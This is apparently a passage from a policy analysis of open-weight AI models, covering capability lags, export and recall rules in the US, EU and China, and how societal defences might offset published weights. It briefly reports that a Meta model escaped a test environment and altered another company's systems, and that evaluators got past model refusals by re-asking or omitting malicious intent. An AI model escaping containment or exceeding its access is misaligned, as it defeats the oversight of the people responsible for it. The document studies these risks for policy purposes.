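| Text as persuasive as a person's | By 2025 | By mid-2026 (inferred) | By end of 2026 (inferred) | Closed |
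| Routine malicious code | 2023 | By 2025 (inferred) | By 2026 (inferred) | Closed |
| Expert-level biology troubleshooting | By December 2025 | No direct test | Unknown | Closing |
| Autonomous network attack | April 2026 | July 2026, in one run of ten | None known | Closing |
| Automated AI research | Partial only | Unknown | Unknown | Open |

**Realistic synthetic images.** Bengio and colleagues list photorealistic images among the things general-purpose AI does well. Stable Diffusion brought image generation to home computers in 2022, and people have widely used modified versions to make abusive images, which shows that safeguards have failed. Decisions about future releases can no longer keep this capability from the public.

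**Persuasive text.** In experiments, AI-generated text can influence people as much as text by human writers, according to Bengio and colleagues. Their claim is about AI in general, not open-weight models. But their review appeared in February 2026, so the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and open-weight models have since passed the general level of those. Users also don't need to remove safeguards to get persuasive text, since a request for a moving appeal looks the same whether the cause is honest or not. It is unknown whether open-weight models have reached the separate capability level of persuading much better than people can.

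**Routine malicious code.** UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models of 2023 could do cybersecurity tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. Open-weight models passed that level long ago, and their refusals do little to prevent misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious tasks CAISI gave it, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to work on ten exploits without stating a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again.

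Models with public weights can now do some harder work too. Software developers often publish the source code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to study it. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to write working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. The attacks needed a single click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. That price may put off an amateur, but organised criminals can afford it, so this capability is already available to them.

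**Expert-level biology troubleshooting.** UK AISI reports that hosted models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work by December 2025. The evidence on open-weight models is older. Zhang reports that the best models in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, some of them open-weight, came within five percentage points of the expert estimate on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting. UK AISI has since estimated that open-weight models generally lag by four to eight months. Adding that lag to December 2025 gives a date between April and August 2026, so open-weight models may well have matched the hosted ones by now.

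CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, but CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct. Even a good score on written questions would not show that a beginner could use the advice in a laboratory, which would take a trial with real people. Public weights may therefore already give beginners usable help without anyone having published a test that would show it, and if they don't yet, the time before they do is getting shorter.

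**Autonomous network attack.** In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. By July, Kimi K3 could do part of the same work. It completed the 32-step attack on "The Last Ones" in one run out of ten and reached step 17 on average. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and two of them completed the attack in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access and tells it to attack.

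An attacker who does not care which company he hits can make up for a low success rate by trying many. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one success against $n$ similar networks is

$$1-0.9^n,$$

or about 65% for ten networks and 90% for 22. One success in ten runs is too little to fix the rate, which could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was also easier than most real ones. Nobody defended it, the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route through existed.

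If open-weight models follow Mythos Preview by the six or seven months that Epoch AI measured for GLM-5.3, one should match it in October or November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on that schedule, and its improvement on Moonshot's own exploit test suggests that it may be a match. But UK AISI warned that its past measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat April's jumps. Until K3.1 Pro is independently tested on a test network, the best description is that open-weight models are catching up quickly.

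**Automated AI research.** Even hosted models do not yet carry out AI research without people, so the window for full automation is open. Partial help is harder to judge. The nearest evidence is how long a software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and finds that the best hosted models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones. If the hosted models' task length doubles every $D$ months, a ratio of $R$ corresponds to a lag of

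$$D\log_2 R = 5.5\times\log_2 1.74\approx 4.4\text{ months}.$$

Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, finds a faster doubling time of 3.9 months for open-weight models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. This is doubtful, because a developer that learns partly from a leader's outputs and published methods will find it harder to improve as it gets closer. Research also involves more than long software tasks. Experiments on advanced models need a lot of computing power, so for some time only a few organisations would be able to speed up AI development, even if the public had a suitable model.

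### Whether catastrophe has become easier

The July 2026 tests of Kimi K3 are consistent with Buytaert's view, from the same month, that no public evidence showed an open-weight model making catastrophe much easier. A model that can break into small, badly defended networks could do a lot of damage, but mostly through theft and extortion. Kimi K3 did not take control in any of the 41 Chrome cases, which suggests that it would struggle against better-protected targets. In biology, OpenAI judged in its study that even a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below the company's High level.

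That view quickly became outdated, because Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek have all published stronger models since the study of gpt-oss. The two that Moonshot tested scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 at exploiting software flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new hosted models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. With a lag of three to eight months, open-weight models should have reached the general ability of those models by the end of August 2026, but nobody has published tests that rule out the same danger from them.

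Equal general ability does not prove equal ability in biology, particularly if a developer filtered its training data. But it is enough to extend the hosted companies' reason for caution to models that nobody can withdraw. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He also says Delangue of Hugging Face overstates the case in arguing that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more.

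Buytaert's statement remains defensible as a report of the public evidence, but it is a poor reason to assume that the danger is small, because the most relevant tests are missing. Evaluators could do much to settle the question by fine-tuning GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on biological material, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and publishing how the models' answers compare with those of experts.

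## What governments can control before and after publication

A government that wants to keep a model's weights private only has to stop one company from publishing them. Once the weights are public, people will still get the model elsewhere even if the company obeys every order. Most laws and draft laws on model weights therefore treat a model differently after publication, and some stop applying to it altogether.

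### The exemption for published technology

US export law distinguished between published and unpublished technology long before modern AI. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, but they do not cover anything "published", meaning available to the public without limits on passing it on. A company may therefore need a licence to send a technical file to a foreign laboratory, but not to post the same file publicly for anyone to download.

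In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this exemption to AI. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computational operations, but exempted open weights of any size. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, judged that the benefits of publishing weights "currently outweigh the risks", which left room for a different judgement about later models.

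BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since nobody would have reason to smuggle out weights worse than those available for free. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS announced the rule's formal revocation only on 16 November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips, according to unwire.hk's *美國堵中國遠程租用 AI 算力漏洞 新加坡等 5 國晶片出口須申請許可* (2026).

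### Orders to shut down or recall a model

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to completely shut down any model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. Taken literally, this would have ruled out publishing weights, so the final text limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled. A developer could have complied by switching off its own machines while thousands of other people kept running the model.

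The bill's stronger protection would have applied before release, by barring developers from publishing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a modified version, would help cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

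The European Union's AI Act has a fairly narrow exemption for open-source models. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to supply some of the technical documentation that the Act requires from other developers, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a licence does not qualify if it makes large users obtain separate permission. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence probably would not qualify, because it requires large hosting companies to enter a separate agreement.

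The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to be in this category. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The security duty makes little sense for a file that anyone can download. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, the security commitment no longer applies once the weights are public. Nor does it apply to any model weaker than one that is already public, an exception much like the one BIS made in 2025.

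The Commission can require a developer to restrict, "withdraw or recall" a model. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as trying to stop its further supply, and recalling it as trying to get it back or disable it. If the Commission ordered Z.AI to recall GLM-5.3, the company could delete its download page, stop serving European customers and ask known business users to switch the model off. But it could not complete the recall, because it has no list of the people who hold copies.

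European companies would have good reason to stop using the model, because national authorities can act against the products they build on it. But under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who fine-tunes a published model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

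The Act is likely to do more good before publication, when the threat of a fine may make a developer test its model properly. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat is weaker for a developer without European business. Özcan and colleagues conclude that existing governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall.

### China's draft of October 2026

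On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of technologies that cannot be exported or need an export licence. Unlike the American rule of 2025, the draft covers weights that a developer intends to publish.

Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table, based mainly on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), lists the entries and exceptions that matter most for model weights.

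| Proposed treatment | Technology or activity |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI that writes malicious code, alters it to escape detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems; models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of Chinese data |
| Licence | Weights, source code and architecture of the most advanced models; AI that helps find software flaws; models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class |
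| Automatic licence | Open-source release of technology that would otherwise need an ordinary licence; running a restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad |
| No control | Technology that is already public; access to a restricted model through an API, app or website; lightweight versions on users' devices |

A model counts as one of the most advanced if it meets any of these thresholds:

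- Its training took at least $10^{26}$ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export, on measures that include overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety and training efficiency.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found that no Chinese model had exceeded the first threshold as of 20 October. The largest training runs used about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, which is above the EU's limit but a fifth of China's. Four models exceeded the second threshold: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.

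The two thresholds give such different results because many Chinese models use only a small share of their weights for each token. As a rule of thumb, training takes

$$C\approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of weights used per token and $D$ the number of training tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights but uses 104 billion at a time, so it would reach $10^{26}$ operations only after about 160 trillion tokens. A model that used all 2.8 trillion would get there after 6 trillion. The size threshold catches models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a developer can stay below it by designing a slightly smaller model.

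The ranking is harder to avoid but also harder to apply, because the draft does not name a ranking body and existing rankings often disagree. A model that ten others have overtaken may no longer need a licence even though it is as dangerous as before, because the ranking, like the other two thresholds, does not measure danger directly.

The entries on hacking come closer to doing so. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes that the ban covers AI with high success rates at tasks such as running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and copying itself. The ban may still miss a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the classification may depend on whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for sensitive targets. They note that AI for finding software flaws, which also has defensive uses,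 would need only a licence.

That licence would be automatic for open-source releases. The commerce ministry says such exports could go ahead once registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences, and that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects the government to monitor releases more than obstruct them, but it could later use the same procedure to delay or block one.

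China's draft rules control the transfer of weights but don't restrict hosted access. The US government did the reverse in June, when it required an export licence for access to Anthropic's hosted models while its rules still exempted published weights. China's approach better reflects what can be undone, since a host can cut off foreign users later but can't recall weights it has transferred. But the draft also exempts AI technology that is already public, apparently including technology it would otherwise ban, so it would not restore control over earlier releases.

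### What followed the draft

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state broadcaster quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, although the model is well above the size threshold. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to hurry, because the final rule would not cover anything they release before it.

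The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

Some developers have become more cautious in the meantime. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. The draft export ban may have contributed to this caution, but it cannot explain all of it. The security review of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was complete before the draft appeared, and Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro only a week afterwards, which left little time to change the model's training.

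Developers may have known about the proposed export restrictions in advance, since the ministry says it consulted leading companies (IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints its answers). Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its weights private, because it can sell access to the model.

### American policy since 2024

The NTIA's 2024 report considered whether the US government should restrict the publication of weights, monitor open-weight models and prepare to act, or promote openness. It recommended monitoring. The chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that restrictions could slow safety research and drive investment and talent abroad, and would leave the risks in place if other countries kept publishing.

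The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so limits on American developers alone would achieve even less than the NTIA feared. But China is now drafting its own limits, which weakens the objection that no other country would act. Open-weight models have also become more dangerous, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed. The US government can now monitor them through CAISI, but CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only after its release, too late to keep the weights private.

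US officials have recently been more concerned with competition than with the permanence of releasing weights. In July 2026 they threatened to punish Chinese developers for distilling American models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the government was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused the United States of politicising trade and technology. Listing Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, could cut it off from American chips and services, but would not in itself stop Americans from downloading the model.

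The government has also set up a voluntary safety review of advanced models, which MacCarthy says apparently excludes open-weight ones. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, which Meta hosts, got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this is no reason to test it less rigorously.

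He is right, and permanence makes his case stronger, because Meta can still withdraw version 1.1 if it fails a test, but published weights can't be recalled. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which is a reason to test it without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, rather than to skip the test.

MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a serious safety test. An article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. This objection is fair for ordinary models, but the ban is meant to end open access to models that fail the test.

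### Whether weights are speech

A US ban on publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein sued over a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing encryption code. An appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

Groups that wrote to the NTIA in 2024, including Mozilla and the Abundance Institute, argued that weights might deserve similar protection because they also convey information, even if only to a computer. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagreed, arguing that there is no general right to distribute weights. The comparison with Bernstein's code is imperfect because programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas, and nobody can read weights that way.

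Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the First Amendment question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. American courts usually expect speech licensing schemes to have precise criteria, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. A short delay for a defined test could meet these conditions more easily than an open-ended power to refuse publication.

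Courts tend to be more suspicious of rules that block speech in advance than of penalties afterwards. This makes it harder to regulate weights, because penalties cannot make a published model private again.

### Control points after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. After publication, governments can still act on repositories, commercial hosts, cloud companies, chip suppliers and users.

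A government can order a site such as Hugging Face to remove a model. MacCarthy thinks this would drive dangerous models onto the dark web, where they would be unattractive to ordinary users. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. Removal would deter casual criminals, but not someone willing to use ModelScope, Alibaba's repository in China. Sites can automatically recognise an exact copy by the file's digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

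Commercial hosts, the firms that provide access to models, are often best placed to act, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). They can stop people who lack the skill or equipment to run a large model themselves from using one, but a customer refused by one host can try another, perhaps in a country with weaker rules.

When customers rent processors and install the model themselves, the cloud company often cannot see what they are running. The compressed version of Kimi K3 needs 18 processors, which would be an ordinary order for a start-up. Identity checks could still deter people who do not want to leave a record, and could help the police find offenders later. They would not stop someone from running a small model at home.

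**Chips.** The US rule of 16 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip controls by renting computing power abroad. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so that operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting them, unwire.hk reports. Nvidia's H100 processor rates about 15,800 units, so the limit corresponds to

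$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800}\approx 760\text{ processors.}$$

That is enough to run about 42 copies of the compressed Kimi K3. But 760 of these processors, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would need about two years to complete a training run of $2\times10^{25}$ operations, the size of China's largest so far. Chip controls can therefore slow the development of new open-weight models, but they do little to stop people from using existing ones.

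Governments can punish users for fraud, hacking and abuse, whatever tools they used. They can also ban possession of certain models. In 2025 the UK government introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the owner had used the tool, which could discourage people from sharing such models openly.

The police still have to find and arrest the offender. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Such hackers' home country may refuse to extradite them. The threat of prison also does little to deter a government's own hackers or a terrorist who expects to die. Against such people, governments have to control other things an attack requires, such as synthetic DNA, or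 make the attack less likely to succeed.

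## What defence must achieve to restore control

Defence can restore control over the harm people do with a published model if it reduces that harm to a tolerable level, but it cannot give the developer back control over the model itself. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA makes the materials for a virus harder to get, but someone who holds the weights can still ask the model how to make one.

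*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that collisions between cars and pedestrians in the United Kingdom rose and later fell. Speed limits and road safety campaigns helped to reduce them without people giving up their cars.

How much harm is tolerable is a political judgement that varies by place. Tse and colleagues judge a release partly by how much harm a society can withstand, so the same model can be acceptable in one society and not in another. But weights become available everywhere at once, and a rich country's defences do not make a release safe for a poor one. A society can also lose control after restoring it, because old weights keep working. A hospital that stops updating its software, for example, becomes as vulnerable as it was before.

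### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes into five steps. A developer creates the capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use leads to an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Much of AI policy tries to influence the first two steps. After publication, people can still influence the last three, and Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, as in climate policy.

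In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal sensitive information. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or discourages it. The company can keep staff contact details private, and the state can credibly threaten punishment. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few of them open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a theft. If the company had placed false documents among the real ones, a buyer could not trust what the thief was selling.

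As a rough model, the yearly harm $H$ is the number of attempts $n$, times their chance of success $s$, times the damage $d$ that each success does:

$$H=n\,s\,d.$$

Suppose a published model quadruples the number of attempts and doubles their chance of success, so that harm rises eightfold. If avoidance then halved the attempts, defence halved their chance of success and remedy halved the damage per success, harm would return to its earlier level, even though no single measure is very effective. This is somewhat optimistic, because measures that stop clumsy attackers leave the skilled ones, who do more damage per success. Remedy also does little about some harms, such as deaths, although it can limit others, as when backup power keeps a hospital open during an attack on the grid.

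Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work. They call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the effect. Society is still far from meeting that standard. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues described existing efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

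### A head start for defenders

Defenders usually get some warning, because the cost of a capability falls gradually. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and have moved beyond it by the time others can afford it. Publishing weights cuts this process short, because other people then need only enough money to run the model, not to train one.

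Leading developers could use their stronger models to protect people from weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues think whether this works depends on how far ahead the leaders are, whether the technology favours attack or defence, and what the law allows. A very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The leaders' advantage shrinks in any task where further improvement stops being useful. An automatic defence for computer networks may need permission to enter sensitive systems and act without case-by-case approval.

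Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that policy can keep track of the most advanced models, since these need huge computing clusters, but cannot keep a fixed capability scarce forever. She imagines a world where nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, and eventually anyone who owned a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

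Toner wants governments to lengthen the buffer in two ways. Developers can delay wide access for a while, and evaluators can forecast a capability before it arrives so that defensive work starts earlier. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less trust in delay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that keeping AI in a few hands is brittle because one leak of weights can defeat the policy. Defences spread across society do not all fail together, and many are useful whether or not an attacker has AI. They say open releases help build resilience by giving more defenders good tools, but advise governments to pursue them cautiously because such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

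In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimated that restrictions buy a few months at most. They accept that testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare, which puts them fairly close to Toner. They also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is bad at, while restricting a few companies takes one order from the executive. This is a serious problem for their own proposal, because governments could give up restrictions and then fail to build the defences.

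### Conditions for success

A defence restores control over the harm done with a published model only if all of these are true:

- The defence exists.
- Defenders can deploy it within the adaptation buffer.
- It covers the weakest targets.
- It still works as other people improve the published model.

Suppose open-weight models lag hosted models by six months, which is within the range that evaluators have measured. If a defence takes 18 months to deploy and work starts when a hosted model first shows the capability, the defence would arrive a year after open-weight models have it.

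| Month | Defence | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Work starts | Lacks the capability |
| 6 | One-third deployed | Matches the hosted models of month 0 |
| 12 | Two-thirds deployed | Matches the hosted models of month 6 |
| 18 | Fully deployed | Matches the hosted models of month 12 |

The defence is a year late. In general, if deployment takes $D$ months, the lag is $L$ and a forecast lets work begin $F$ months before the capability appears, people are exposed for

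$$\max(0,\;D-L-F)$$

months. To be ready in time, defenders would have to start a year before any model had the capability, or deploy three times as fast. The defence also faces stronger models than the one it was designed for, since by month 18 the public can download the equivalent of a hosted model a year newer.

Partial deployment helps, but how much depends on how attackers choose their targets. If they chose at random, 12 months of exposure with steadily improving coverage would do as much harm as four months with no defence at all. Attackers who look for unprotected targets would do more harm, and may hardly notice a measure that protects 90% of hospitals until they run out of the other 10%. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that are under-defended now, and these will probably also be the last to install new defences.

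A repair to PHP, the programming language behind most websites, shows that a head start can help defenders but has limits. In August 2026, people using AI models, including OpenAI's, privately reported flaws that let anyone run commands on a server without a password. PHP's maintainers had two months to prepare a fix before the flaws became public in October, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece by a cybersecurity researcher at Vanderbilt University. But Amazon saw an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the announcement, and within days attackers were breaking into systems in four countries. A fix protects only the websites that install it. The researcher adds that nobody would have had those two months if an attacker had found the flaws first with an open-weight model.

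The formula also does not account for defenders' other work. PHP was one of several serious disclosures that month, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that emergency responders were strained. He takes the strain as a sign that the system is working. It may be, but stretched teams will take longer over the next repair, which makes $D$ larger.

People can also make a published model more dangerous after defenders have prepared for it. Toner worries that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders therefore need to test their measures against a model that someone has fine-tuned for attack, and repeat the tests as methods improve. A defence that does not depend on the model's level of capability, such as an offline backup, should stay effective longer than one that detects the model's current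 patterns of behaviour.

### What a useful delay is worth

In the two-period example, with a 5% chance of danger and a harm of 30, publishing at once was worth 0.5 and waiting was worth $0.95-1.45r$, where $r$ is the chance that a rival publishes an equal model. Now suppose that defenders use the delay to halve the harm. If the model is dangerous and a rival publishes it, people get a benefit of 1 and a harm of 15, a net loss of 14. Waiting is then worth

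$$0.95-0.05\times14\,r=0.95-0.70r.$$

Waiting is better than publishing at once if $r$ is below about 0.64, up from 0.31 without the defence. The last column of the table covers the case where hosting the model first also gives defenders time to halve the remaining harm, which makes hosting worth $1.65-0.55r$.

| Chance of a rival release | Publish now | Wait, no defence | Wait, harm halved | Host first, later harm halved |
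|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.48 |
| 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1.10 |

If defenders cut the harm by two-thirds, waiting would be as good as publishing immediately, even if a rival were certain to publish. That weakens the argument that someone else will publish the model anyway, because a rival's release does less damage if people are ready for it.

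A delay can be valuable even if it doesn't restore control. If a model's harm is 30 times its benefit, halving the harm still leaves 15 times the benefit, so nobody should publish a model known to be dangerous. Defenders would have to prevent about 97% of the harm for publication to do more good than harm.

The calculation also attributes the whole improvement to the delay. Suppose instead that defenders would work just as fast after publication, and that half of the harm would come in the second period. Publishing immediately would then cause a harm of 22.5 and have a value of about 0.88, and waiting would be better only if $r$ were below about 0.11. The value of a delay therefore depends on how much defenders use it for work they would otherwise do too late.

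### Whether defenders need the same open models

Some people object that withholding weights also holds back defenders. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Joshua Saxe argues for wide access because defenders outnumber attackers, have far more processors, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He also thinks skilled attackers gain less from AI because they can already break into any organisation they want.

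The objection is right if nobody can use a model during the delay, because defenders then learn little from it, the harm does not halve, and the break-even point falls back towards 0.31. But defenders can use a model without its weights being public. Saxe himself wants hosted models with strong security skills to be widely available under monitoring, because attackers will avoid a monitored service. He also wants American developers to publish more weights, but partly because he thinks it would be risky for them to abandon that market.

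Giving both sides a model at the same time may leave defenders worse off. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer's release decision as a game in which the developer moves first, then an attacker and a defender compete. The defender's success depends on how much better its AI is than the attacker's, not on how good both are. Suppose an attacker needs 25 days to find and exploit a flaw, while a defender needs 25 days to find and repair it and another 25 to test and install the repair. If AI makes everything except testing and installation ten times as fast, the attacker needs 2.5 days and the defender 27.5. The defender would need a 25-day head start to finish at the same time as the attacker.

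Giving defenders early access was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the paper's simulations. These percentages are weak evidence about real releases because the inputs came from estimates elicited with language models, but the point about testing time doesn't depend on the percentages.

Early access can also leave out some defenders, because a developer will tend to invite organisations it knows, and a small hospital may never hear of the programme. Some defenders can manage with models that are already public. Hugging Face fell back on open-weight models when hosted ones refused its requests. The security lead for Apertus, Switzerland's open model, told Swissinfo that the model can find flaws, suggest repairs and reconstruct an attack from logs, although it has considerable limitations (*Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*). Neither weights nor early access would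 help much at a school with no security staff, because it needs somebody to install the repairs.

### Promised defences

Developers can also use "society will adapt" as an excuse to publish before anyone has adapted. The developer gets credit for the release immediately, while other people have to build and pay for the defence, and they may not do so.

In the example, publishing at once would be worth 1.25 if a defence that halved the harm were already in place, and 0.5 if it never came. With no rival in sight, publishing before the defence exists is better than waiting only if the defence has at least a 60% chance of arriving before the harm begins. Hosting the model first would be better than publishing at once, even if the defence were certain to arrive in time.

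Outsiders can check whether a promised defence has been delivered. Commey asks anyone who claims that a restriction gains time, or that a release spreads useful capability, to name the people affected and state what protection can be deployed and when. In July 2026, the White House announced one possible protection, a clearinghouse meant to verify flaws found with AI and report them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. A developer should not count it as a defence until there is evidence of how quickly operators, including the slowest, repair the flaws reported to them.

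Özcan and colleagues, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, want stronger safeguards and common release standards alongside societal resilience, so that a plan to build resilience does not become an excuse to skip deciding whether a model is safe to publish. Their approach would also need to guard against the opposite excuse, since a developer that prefers to sell access can always say that the defences are not ready. Requiring the developer to name the missing defence, the test that would show it works and a date for reviewing the decision would make both excuses harder to use.

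## How defence fares against four kinds of harm

In 2026 two leading AI developers gave selected organisations their best hacking models before the public could use them. Computer security is therefore the best place to see what defenders do with a head start. Defenders have prepared less for biological attack, AI-made images of child sexual abuse and autonomous systems, and much less has been measured in those areas. For all four harms, the defence has to exist, arrive in time, cover the weakest targets and keep working as models improve.

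### How many software flaws early access revealed

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Many of them build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Within weeks they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

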